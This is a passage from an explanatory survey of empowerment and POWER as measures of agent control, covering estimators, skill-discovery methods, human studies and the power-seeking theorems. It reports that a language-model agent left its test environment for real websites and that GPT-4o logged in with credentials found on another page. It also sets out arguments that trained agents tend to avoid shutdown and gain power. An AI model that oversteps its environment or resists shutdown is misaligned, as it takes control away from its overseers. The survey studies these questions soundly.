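The same task produced the clearest example of a lower bound that ranks states wrongly. In one dataset, nearly all recordings near the ball showed the robot dribbling it. When Garg and colleagues made the penalty for departing from recorded actions ten times stronger, every skill dribbled the ball there. Because the skills became indistinguishable, the map showed low empowerment near the ball, where it should have peaked, even though the robot had lost none of its options. The team found that the penalty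 generally had to lie within a range of about one order of magnitude to give good estimates, and it is hard to know whether it does without a map that a person can check.

### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied contrastive estimation to language model agents that browse websites and use software tools. Their estimator, EELMA, measures effective empowerment. In this paper, that means how much information an agent's next action carries about a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

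Counting outcomes fails with text because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states, though they describe the same one. EELMA converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains one classifier to match later observations to the present observation and action, and another to match them to the present observation alone. The difference between their scores estimates how much information the action adds about later observations. Each classifier's training objective gives a lower bound on the information it estimates, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

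Song and colleagues tested EELMA in a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true empowerment values. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values across states was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the grid-world observations at random, direct counting was off by 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05 bits.

They then tested whether the score could stand in for a test of ability. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic browsing tasks, the score correlated strongly with average reward across four models (0.83 to 0.94) on three of the four types of site. It was unrelated to reward on the fourth, a shop where many tasks required reasoning about prices. Pooled over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16.

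In the exceptions, behavior that didn't help with the task raised the score. Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its Reddit trajectories. This raised its empowerment even though it failed the tasks. The score was wrong as a measure of ability, but it might be useful for detecting agents that stray out of bounds. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest because they invented many kinds of invalid command, each of which produced a different error message.

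Goals can also inflate EELMA's score. Suppose an agent's first click does nothing, but the agent happens to click left when its task is to find a printer and right when its task is to find a camera. The click then predicts which page the agent ends up on, even though it doesn't affect the outcome. EELMA doesn't take the goal as an input, so it can't distinguish such prediction from control.

Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094, although the estimator was given no information about the importance of logins. The difference was clear for passwords (0.154 against −0.112 bits) but not statistically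 significant for usernames, which had few invalid entries.

True mutual information is never negative, so the negative scores for failed logins are off by at least a tenth of a bit, which is more than a third of the score for a successful login. A monitor could still use EELMA to choose which actions in a long log a person should check first, but a fixed alarm threshold in bits would need calibrating for each environment.

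## What do agents learn when empowerment is their reward?

The earliest agents driven by empowerment had an exact model of a small world, so they had nothing to learn and only had to decide where to go. Klyubin and colleagues studied mazes and grids with boxes. On their grid, a box that an agent can both push and see raises the agent's empowerment, so an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment goes to any such box within range.

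In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani used a block world inspired by Minecraft, with agents that could walk and pick up, put down or destroy blocks. For each possible next action, an agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where it ended up. It then took the action with the highest count.

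Under this rule, agents that could move in different ways built different worlds. Each agent started on flat earth in a space three blocks wide, three deep and eight high. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and piled the earth into staircases. One that could fly cleared the blocks out of its way. One that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole. The climber's and the flyer's worlds each suited the kind of agent that made them better than the other kind.

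The score of the agent that stayed put still counted the places at the bottom of holes it could have dug but didn't. The paper mentions a proposed variant, sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which an agent could return.

In another world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, laid it over the stream and walked across. It chose only its next action each time, and each step towards the bridge happened to raise its count, so it built the bridge without planning to. It also avoided the lava without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent's actions all have the same result, which makes its empowerment log₂ 1, or 0 bits. When the lava spread across the land, agents with the same starting position survived in different ways because random sampling led them to different actions. One made an island,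 another dug tunnels, and another stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

These agents could simulate exactly where the lava would go. An agent without a model of its world has to explore first, and it isn't obvious that rewarding empowerment would make it do so. Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, compared a bonus inspired by empowerment with one for novelty in three small grid worlds. Apart from these bonuses, agents earned a reward only at the end of each task. The empowerment bonus measured how much knowing the agent's last action improved the prediction of what it would sense next.

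The results were mixed across ten training runs per agent. In a chain of three rooms, the agent with the novelty bonus took about 330,000 steps on average to start succeeding reliably, compared with 670,000 for the agent with the empowerment bonus and 6.7 million for the agent with neither. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key, the agent with the empowerment bonus was fastest, taking 210,000 steps compared with 280,000 for the agent with the novelty bonus. There was no significant difference in the third environment. Seeking control can help an agent explore, but these tasks give no reason to prefer it to curiosity in general.

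### Learning skills from one starting point

Massari and colleagues rewarded an agent for the control it was exercising, called effective empowerment, rather than the most it could exercise. Most progress with neural networks has come from work on this quantity, under the name mutual-information skill discovery. The agent draws a random label and follows the skill for that label, while a classifier predicts the label from the outcome. The reward is log₂ [q(z | outcome) / p(z)], where p(z) is the probability of drawing label z and q(z | outcome) is the classifier's estimate of the probability of z given the outcome. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and outcome, as Mohamed and Rezende's decoder gives for action sequences.

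The methods differ in what they count as the outcome. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji and colleagues) lists the main choices. Variational Intrinsic Control (Gregor and colleagues, 2017) uses the state in which the skill ends, given where it began. DIAYN, or "Diversity Is All You Need" (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019), uses the states that the skill visits. DADS, or Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills (Sharma and colleagues, 2020), uses the next state, given the current one. METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2024) approximately uses the current and next states as a pair.

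Suppose a robot has two skills. It can walk clockwise or anticlockwise around a block of houses, and with either skill it stops after a whole number of laps.

| Method | Outcome that should reveal the label | Information about the two skills |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Intrinsic Control | Final state, given the start | 0 bits |
| DIAYN | A visited state | 0 bits |
| DADS | Next state, given the current one | 1 bit |
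| METRA | Current and next state together | 1 bit |

Both skills end where they began and spend equal time at every point on the route, so neither the final state nor any other single state shows the direction of travel, but a single step from one state to the next does.

METRA gives a robot no total reward for a lap that ends where it began. It represents each state s by a list of numbers φ(s) and scores a step as z · (φ(s′) − φ(s)), where z is the skill's label, also a list of numbers, and s′ is the next state. When you add up these scores along a route, the intermediate terms cancel and leave z · (φ(end) − φ(start)), which is zero for a closed loop. To earn a reward, the robot has to end in a state whose φ is far from that of the starting state. This favours sustained movements that spread out over the available space.

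None of these methods teaches an agent where it should be. They usually train skills from a fixed starting state, or from slight variations on it. A robot that always practises one-step skills at the dead end of a corridor can score at most 1 bit, and its score doesn't reflect the 2 bits available at the junction. An agent seeking potential empowerment would need to estimate how many distinct skills each state could support, go to the state that could support the most, and stay there.

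Drawing labels evenly from a finite set, as DIAYN and the original implementation of Variational Intrinsic Control do, can also lower the estimate of empowerment. With two labels, an agent at the worn switch from the Blahut–Arimoto example would have to press half the time, which gives 0.311 bits, while pressing 40% of the time gives 0.322. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that drawing labels evenly from a continuous range avoids this loss.

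### Empowerment as a radius

The same paper explains geometrically how skills relate to good places to be. An agent following a policy spends some discounted share of its time in each state. In a world with three states, the shares add up to 1, so you can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent spending all the time in one state. The policies available from a given start fill a straight-sided region of the triangle. With more states, the region is a higher-dimensional shape with flat faces, called a polytope.

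Extending a 2022 result of Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is the radius of this region:

𝔈(s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p ‖ q)

Here P(s₀) is the set of distributions the agent can reach from s₀, and q is a candidate for its centre. Distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which measures how easily you could tell samples of p from samples of q. The best centre minimises the distance to the farthest reachable distribution, and that minimum distance is the empowerment.

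The worn switch is a simple example if we look only at the lamp after one action. Leaving the switch alone never lights the lamp and pressing it lights the lamp half the time, so the agent can give the lamp any probability of being lit from 0 to 0.5. The region is a line between those two values. Its midpoint, 0.25, is 0.42 bits from the distribution for leaving the switch alone and 0.21 bits from the one for pressing it. The centre is at 0.2, where both distances are 0.32 bits, which is the switch's capacity. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm moved the centre along this line until the two ends were equally far away.

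The best skills always lie at corners (vertices) of the region. A skill between two corners behaves like a random mixture of them, which makes it harder to recognise. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward also ends up at a corner, because the average reward is a weighted sum of the shares of time. The skills in a set that achieves potential empowerment are therefore solutions to tasks nobody has set yet. However, there may be far too many corners to list. A grid with 25 states and 5 actions can have up to 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. For their experiments, Ji and colleagues found a sample of corners by maximising random rewards.

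On an open five-by-five grid, the middle square had the highest empowerment. In another grid of the same size, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and most of the space was closed to it until it picked up a key at the top. The agent fetched the key and returned to the middle square. That square had higher empowerment once the agent held the key, because the agent's choices from there led to a wider range of futures.

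Doorways can also have high empowerment, as Ji and colleagues found when they added walls with a narrow opening to a larger grid. They explain this by the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a particular place. At the junction with four outcomes, an agent that picks a skill at random on every attempt needs four attempts on average, while one that commits to the right skill needs one. On a log scale, the reduction is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1, or 2 bits. In general, potential empowerment equals the largest average reduction of this kind.

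### Gathering control and spending it

*Scaling Empowered Agents* applies this idea with two policies. The first increases the agent's empowerment by moving it to states that offer many skills, and the second uses that empowerment by carrying out a skill. The first policy runs for the first 100 steps of an episode. The agent then draws a random label and follows the corresponding skill until the episode ends. At each state, the first policy's reward is the average value of starting eight randomly drawn skills from that state.

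Switching between the policies lets the agent practise skills in the places where it intends to use them. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between fitting the classifier and improving the skills never reduces the skills' information if the classifier fits perfectly. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition.

The agent trained in a fast version of Crafter, with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers each. It never received points, and the classifier's only input was the agent's inventory. By the end of training, the agent consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic rewards.

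That comparison needs some care. The figure of 5.5 comes from an earlier paper rather than a new run. Ji and colleagues say the amount of training was the same, but they give their own as 1 billion steps in one place and 2 billion in another, so longer training may explain part of the gap. Many of the achievements also involve collecting materials or making tools, which change the inventory, and this gives an advantage to an agent that seeks control over its inventory.

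In one episode, the gathering policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, running different skills led the agent to sleep, make a pickaxe, plant a sapling, collect stone, build a furnace or defeat an enemy. The policy was rewarded for acquiring the wood and the table only because they increased what the agent could do next.

Early in training, the agents also learned to surround themselves with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appeared. Ji and colleagues call these structures houses and show examples from all five training runs, but they selected the examples and don't report how often the agents built one. The agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so avoiding death doesn't explain everything the agents rewarded for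 empowerment did.

The method also worked in continuous worlds, where the earlier methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues had struggled. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena when the classifier's input was the robot's whole state, and to the ball when the input was only the ball's position. Its skills then moved the robot or the ball in different directions. A robot gripper moved behind three cubes and stayed there, and its skills knocked the cubes in different directions.

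Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered:

- **Switching between policies.** When every skill began from the start of the episode, the gathering policy no longer reached the middle of the arena or the cubes, and the Crafter agent made few achievements.
- **How the classifier compares states.** Ji and colleagues used METRA's form of score, based on the difference between two representations. With a more flexible network, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares instead of 539. In the version where the classifier saw the robot's whole state, the flexible network gave higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour.
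- **How the classifier gets its examples.** In Crafter, it worked best to copy a state and run fresh random skills from it, so that the starting state carried no information about the label. With examples taken from anywhere in a run, the estimated empowerment collapsed, although the agent still made many achievements.

Another test makes it harder to attribute the Crafter results to empowerment alone. To be a true lower bound on empowerment, the reward has to compare the classifier's score for the correct label with its scores for other labels. This comparison discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training and phased it in over the next 50%. Agents trained with it from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents trained without it unlocked the most, more than nine, but their reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. Agents seem to need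 a different reward to discover what the world contains before empowerment can guide them well.

### Does empowerment prepare an agent for unknown tasks?

Salge, Glackin and Polani hypothesised that artificial agents that seek empowerment behave in ways useful for many different goals. To test this mathematically, Ji and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned its skills at some state and then finds out how much each state is worth. It picks the skill with the highest average reward. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero, so no state is favoured in advance. In the simplest case, the variance of the rewards equals the number of states. J is the agent's expected return averaged over all such draws, which would be zero for an agent with only one skill.

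In a world with discrete states, the theorem guarantees that

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the skills' mutual information in nats. One bit is 0.69 nats, so each bit guarantees about 0.34 points. Suppose an agent can choose between two targets and always reaches the one it chooses. If we ignore the time spent at the start, it has 1 bit, which guarantees 0.34 points, and its actual average is 0.80. The guarantee is therefore real but loose, and it gets looser as the number of skills grows.

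A guaranteed minimum return also doesn't show which start has the higher average return. In one of the paper's examples, a second start offers three targets, but the agent hits the one it aims for only 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The start's empowerment is only 0.57 bits, yet its average return is 0.95 points, because an extra target can be worth more than perfect aim.

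Part of that difference arises because the paper scales rewards to have a larger variance when there are more targets. If every reward had a variance of 1, the two-target start would average slightly more, 0.56 points to 0.55. But the reversal returns if the agent's aim improves to 80%. The three-target start then averages 0.59 points, although it still has only 0.66 bits of empowerment, so an agent that went wherever empowerment was highest would choose the worse place to wait for a task.

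The guarantee fails altogether in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. Imagine 1,024 skills that each lead to a different location within a millimetre of the same spot. With a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect sensors, they give the agent 9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre, the best skill can earn at most 0.0018 points more than the worst. Adding more such skills raises empowerment without limit but leaves this maximum benefit unchanged. Adding artificial noise, as Jung and colleagues did, would keep the number of bits finite, but someone has to decide how small a difference is too small to matter.

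Discrete worlds also have a counterexample, in which the rewards depend on something the skills don't affect. Suppose 1,024 buttons each bring up a different picture, but the reward depends only on the temperature of the room. The agent has 10 bits of control over the pictures and gains nothing from any of them. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of skills. If the rewards vary at least a little in every direction, some guarantee still holds, but it shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance. When that variance is a hundredth of what the original theorem assumes, the guarantee is a tenth as large.

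In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) describes how an agent rewarded for empowerment might spend its time flipping a switch with many settings or writing random symbols in a notebook. Ten random letters carry 47 bits, and the agent can produce them without learning anything about the rest of the world. Belikov suggests giving agents a limited supply of energy and making their movements unreliable when it runs low. Empowerment would then fall as well, and the agent would have to leave its notebook to recharge. Belikov proposes experiments to test this but reports none.

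The hypothesis is therefore true in a limited sense. Empowerment prepares an agent for tasks when the states are discrete and equally likely to matter. In Crafter, both the game and the choice of inventory helped, since the agent could control largely what the designers valued.

### Do people seek empowerment?

Some of the evidence that people enjoy control for its own sake comes from babies. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon joined a baby's foot to a mobile. Babies as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In related experiments, they smiled and cooed when their own actions had a consistent effect, but not when the same effect happened by itself. A 2023 study found that babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. Keeping still gave them less movement to watch but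 let them find out what difference kicking made.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked at whether adults playing a game about making new objects favoured objects that would be useful for making further ones. Yiu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that empowerment describes adult exploration well. This kind of usefulness captures the idea of keeping options open, but it isn't the same as the capacity of a channel from actions to sensor readings.

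Yiu and colleagues separated control from variety in their own experiments. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that changed the size of a star. Each machine had small, medium and large slots. One matched the star's size to the slot's, one always made the same size, and one made a random size. Empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the matching machine. It is 0 bits on the other two because the choice of slot doesn't affect the star's size, even though the same-size machine is perfectly predictable.

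When Yiu and colleagues added a very small slot to every machine and asked for a very small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults used that slot on the matching machine. The researchers put the chance rate at a third. Many participants also worked out that the machine would do the same for hats and could make light bulbs brighter or dimmer, so they had understood which machine gave them control and could apply that knowledge to new objects.

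People can understand control without wanting it, however. Someone who has to make a very small star needs the matching machine whether or not they enjoy having options. A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used one machine where the slot controlled size while brightness varied at random, and another where the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. Both machines offered three controllable outcomes and so the same number of bits. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the one that controlled size. Most chose the other machine for making brighter things. Their choices depended on the task, which a count of bits doesn't take into account.

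The best test of an intrinsic drive was a question in the first experiment about which machine people would keep to play with. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the matching machine. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but only 31% of the children did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups were also more interested in the random machine for play than for work. If empowerment were children's main drive when they have no task, the matching machine should have been their clear favourite for play.

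## How is power defined by what an agent could attain?

Empowerment depends on how many results an agent can bring about and how reliably, but not on how valuable those results might be. Turner and colleagues start with the value of the results, averaged over many reward functions that each represent a goal the agent might have. For a reward function R, the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted total reward that the best policy would earn from state s with discount factor γ. The average optimal value is the mean of V*_R(s, γ) over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

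Suppose a robot at a junction must enter one of two rooms on its next step and stay there forever. The junction and each room have a fixed reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The junction's reward averages 1/2 and the better room's averages 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, the steps after the present one have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the average optimal value is 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. At 0.99 it is 1/2 + 99 × 2/3 = 66.5.

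This number has two faults as a measure of power. It includes half a point for being at the junction, which the robot can no longer change. It also grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, although the robot still has only two rooms to choose from. Turner and colleagues correct both faults in their definition of POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ divides the rest by the total weight of all later steps, which gives an average reward per step. The robot's POWER is therefore 6/9 at the lower discount factor and 66/99 at the higher one, or 2/3 in both cases.

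With k rooms instead of two, POWER is the expected value of the best of k uniform draws. All k draws fall below x with probability xᵏ, so the mean of the best draw is k/(k + 1). In the locked-room example, this gives the prisoner, with 4 positions, an average best value of 0.80 and the key-holder, with 16, an average of 0.94. Going from one room to two raises a robot's POWER by 0.17, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by 0.0001.

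A robot that has shut down for good still has a POWER of 1/2, because the one state left to it is worth 1/2 on average. If every reward rose by 1 point, every state's POWER would also rise by 1, though the agent could do nothing new. Oberman (2026) objects to POWER partly for this reason in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, arguing that a measure of power should track an agent's ability to change outcomes, not how good the reachable outcomes already are. POWER values are meaningful only for comparing states under the same distribution of rewards.

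The difference in POWER between two states depends mostly on what the agent can't undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, leaving a room lowers an agent's POWER by at most 0.01 when the agent can return in one step, but the loss can be far larger if the door locks behind the agent.

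POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each goal. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five permanent states, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of an enormous number. With uniform rewards, the agent scores 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows all five.

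### The power-seeking theorems

In this theory, one action is more power-seeking than another if the states it leads to have higher POWER on average. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open is usually also power-seeking in the symmetric environments where most reward functions make it optimal.

A graph with four states illustrates the argument. From the starting state, a robot can either switch itself off, which puts it permanently in a shutdown state, or enter room A. From there, it can move back and forth between rooms A and B or stay in either one indefinitely. It can never return to the start, so the start's reward doesn't affect its choice.

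If a reward function makes switching off strictly better than carrying on, it must assign the shutdown state a higher reward than A, because otherwise the robot would do at least as well by staying in A. Swapping these two rewards makes carrying on strictly better, since the robot can now get the higher reward by staying in A, while switching off brings only the lower one. Each reward function that favours switching off has a different partner of this kind, so at least as many reward functions favour carrying on as favour switching off.

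With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six possible arrangements:

| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best choice for a patient robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Carry on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Carry on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Carry on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Carry on |

The swap turns the first arrangement into the fourth and the second into the third. The last two are each other's partners, and the robot carries on in both because room B is an extra option with no counterpart on the shutdown side. If the discount factor is below 0.5, though, the robot switches off in the fifth arrangement because it would have to spend a step in A on its way to B, and the count becomes three against three.

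A reward function's orbit is the set of all ways to reassign its rewards to the states. "Most reward functions" means that in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour carrying on as favour switching off, so a tie is enough. Each arrangement counts once, however likely anyone is to choose it. Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions. If a distribution treats all states alike, rearranging it changes nothing, so carrying on is at least as likely to be preferred as switching off. With independent uniform rewards, for example, a very patient robot prefers to switch off with probability 1/3.

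Real environments rarely contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares the patterns of behaviour that an agent could settle into forever, regardless of how it gets there. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, these agents tend to end up in the larger set. A shutdown state provides only one pattern, so they tend to avoid it whenever there are at least two other states where they could stay. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that walks into a ghost gets a single "game over" screen, while one that survives can reach thousands of lasting patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most don't resemble the game's score.

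The tendency to seek power is stronger when the agent has more to lose. Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of 100 states, including shutdown, and each state has a different reward. Shutdown is then best in only 1 of every 100 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a general lower bound of this kind, under which the share of goals that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake.

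Moving to the state with the highest POWER isn't always optimal. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. The northern state gives access to three permanent outcomes, two of which are also available from the north-east. North is the better choice only when the third outcome is the best, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, going north is a longer route to the best outcome.

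### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents seldom see the whole state of the world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument holds for a decision-maker that is retargetable, whether or not it is optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its parameters can make it prefer a different set of outcomes.

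One example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six numbers lead to B. The rule doesn't maximise anything, but it can be retargeted, because changing the number from 1 to any other changes the choice from A to B. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that chooses A whatever the number, because that rule can't be retargeted.

The same pattern holds for a careless robot that goes to the best of the three permanent states 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. In the two arrangements where shutdown has the highest reward, the robot shuts down with probability 0.8. In the other four, that probability is 0.1. So although the robot is far from optimal, it is still more likely to stay on than to shut down in most arrangements.

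Training raises a further problem, because it selects some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study an agent that has learned from one set of situations and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new one. They show that swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state, which the agent can keep revisiting, can retarget the agent away from shutdown. The swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training.

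Suppose training never reached either state. The agent's learned reward is 5 for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 0.2 per step for the recurrent state. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the recurrent state is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0.2, so the agent stays. Both reward functions fit the training data equally well but lead to opposite behaviour. If the recurrent state were ten steps away and the discount factor were 0.5, staying would be worth only about 0.01 even after the swap, and the agent would still shut down, so the result requires a high enough discount factor.

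Both extensions still count possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. The result for trained agents shows that training data can fail to determine how an agent responds to shutdown, but a real training process may heavily favour some of the reward functions consistent with that data over others.

### Does the choice of rewards do the work?

The distribution of rewards affects both the size of POWER and the ranking of states. If each position is worth 1 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise, the prisoner with 4 positions has a POWER of 0.04 and the key-holder with 16 has 0.15. The key nearly quadruples POWER in this case, but raises it by less than a fifth when rewards are uniform. A distribution that rewards only the shutdown state gives that state the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues respond to this problem by counting over rearrangements of the distribution, because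 those that favour other states outnumber those that favour shutdown.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much one can conclude without relying on a particular distribution. Tarsney also drops the theorems' assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Instead, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Its power depends on the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it could bring about. Tarsney then imagines an agent with random goals that favour no outcome in advance.

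If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, this agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first. Survival meets the first condition if a living agent can always do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one. Free information can meet it too, since the agent can ignore the information, although it may not add a new lottery.

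Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking can predict what an agent with random goals will prefer. For example, an agent might choose between two menus, each with the same four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each.

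| Worth of the four outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Three worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.6 on average | 0.6 on average |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to make the best outcome likely. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the menus happen to tie. None of these assumptions about rewards favours any outcome in advance, so symmetry alone isn't enough to determine which menu gives more power.

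Oberman reaches a similar position by comparing the whole sets of futures an agent could induce. One state is at least as powerful as another if its set contains the other's, or equivalently, if it is at least as good for every utility function. Measures that never fall when the set grows, including POWER and empowerment, agree on such pairs. They can disagree when neither set contains the other, as with a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel.

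Tarsney thinks these results predict most when an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power, where absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No position ranks above absolute power, whatever the agent's goals. Suppose five outcomes are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an agent without power gets one at random, worth 0.5 on average. It would try for absolute power whenever the risk of ending up with the worst outcome was below one half. Tarsney expects the theorems to predict much less in a world where nobody can get near absolute power and seeking it means giving up other good things.

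### Does seeking POWER lead to disaster?

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but leave open whether or when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else. In 2022, Turner went further and predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

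Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support such a conclusion. An agent seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to achieve goals, and those goals might include saving whales or helping people. An agent can also want power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help most people with many of their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would value power so much more than human welfare that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it.

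Thorstad also questions the counting of arrangements. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so it matters whether it could easily have had the others. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, but their good behaviour isn't a matter of luck, however many possible crimes we list. Thorstad expects a capable AI trained on reasonably good data to be similar. Krakovna and Kramár's result partly answers this, because it covers only rearrangements that fit the training data, but it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each of them.

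In a third objection, Thorstad applies the theorem to an agent whose single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the four-state robot had ten such states in place of shutdown, each with an independent uniform reward, a very patient version would enter Dreamland with probability 10/12. If this prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would value the ten states about equally, then counting states is also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown. The prediction depends on the rewards of all these states varying independently, and nothing in the graph justifies that assumption.

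Tarsney accepts that one person's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping that another member suggested, each would have absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

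The theorems are therefore sound but prove less than the larger argument requires. They show that an agent will accept shutdown only if it has a particular kind of goal, and that a designer can't assume it will have one. Counting arrangements can't settle whether training produces such goals or how much harm an agent would do to stay on.

### Counting the states within reach

The simplest way to avoid choosing rewards is to count the states an agent can reach. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after exactly n steps. Turner and colleagues show that it may therefore never converge as n grows. For example, suppose a robot must move at every step, from a hall into any of three rooms and from each room back to the hall. If it starts in the hall, it can be in any of the three rooms after an odd number of steps but only in the hall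 after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 1.58 bits and 0. Counting every state it can reach within n steps solves this problem, because that number never falls as n grows.

A plain count gives a state a thousand steps away as much weight as one a single step away. A discounted count adds γᵈ for each state, where d is the fewest steps the agent needs to reach it. Suppose eight rooms open directly off one landing, while another landing leads to a corridor with nine places along it and twelve rooms at the far end, ten steps from the landing. The plain and discounted counts both include the landing itself.

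| | Landing with eight rooms | Landing with the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 9 | 22 |
| Discounted count, γ = 0.99 | 8.9 | 20.4 |
| Discounted count, γ = 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

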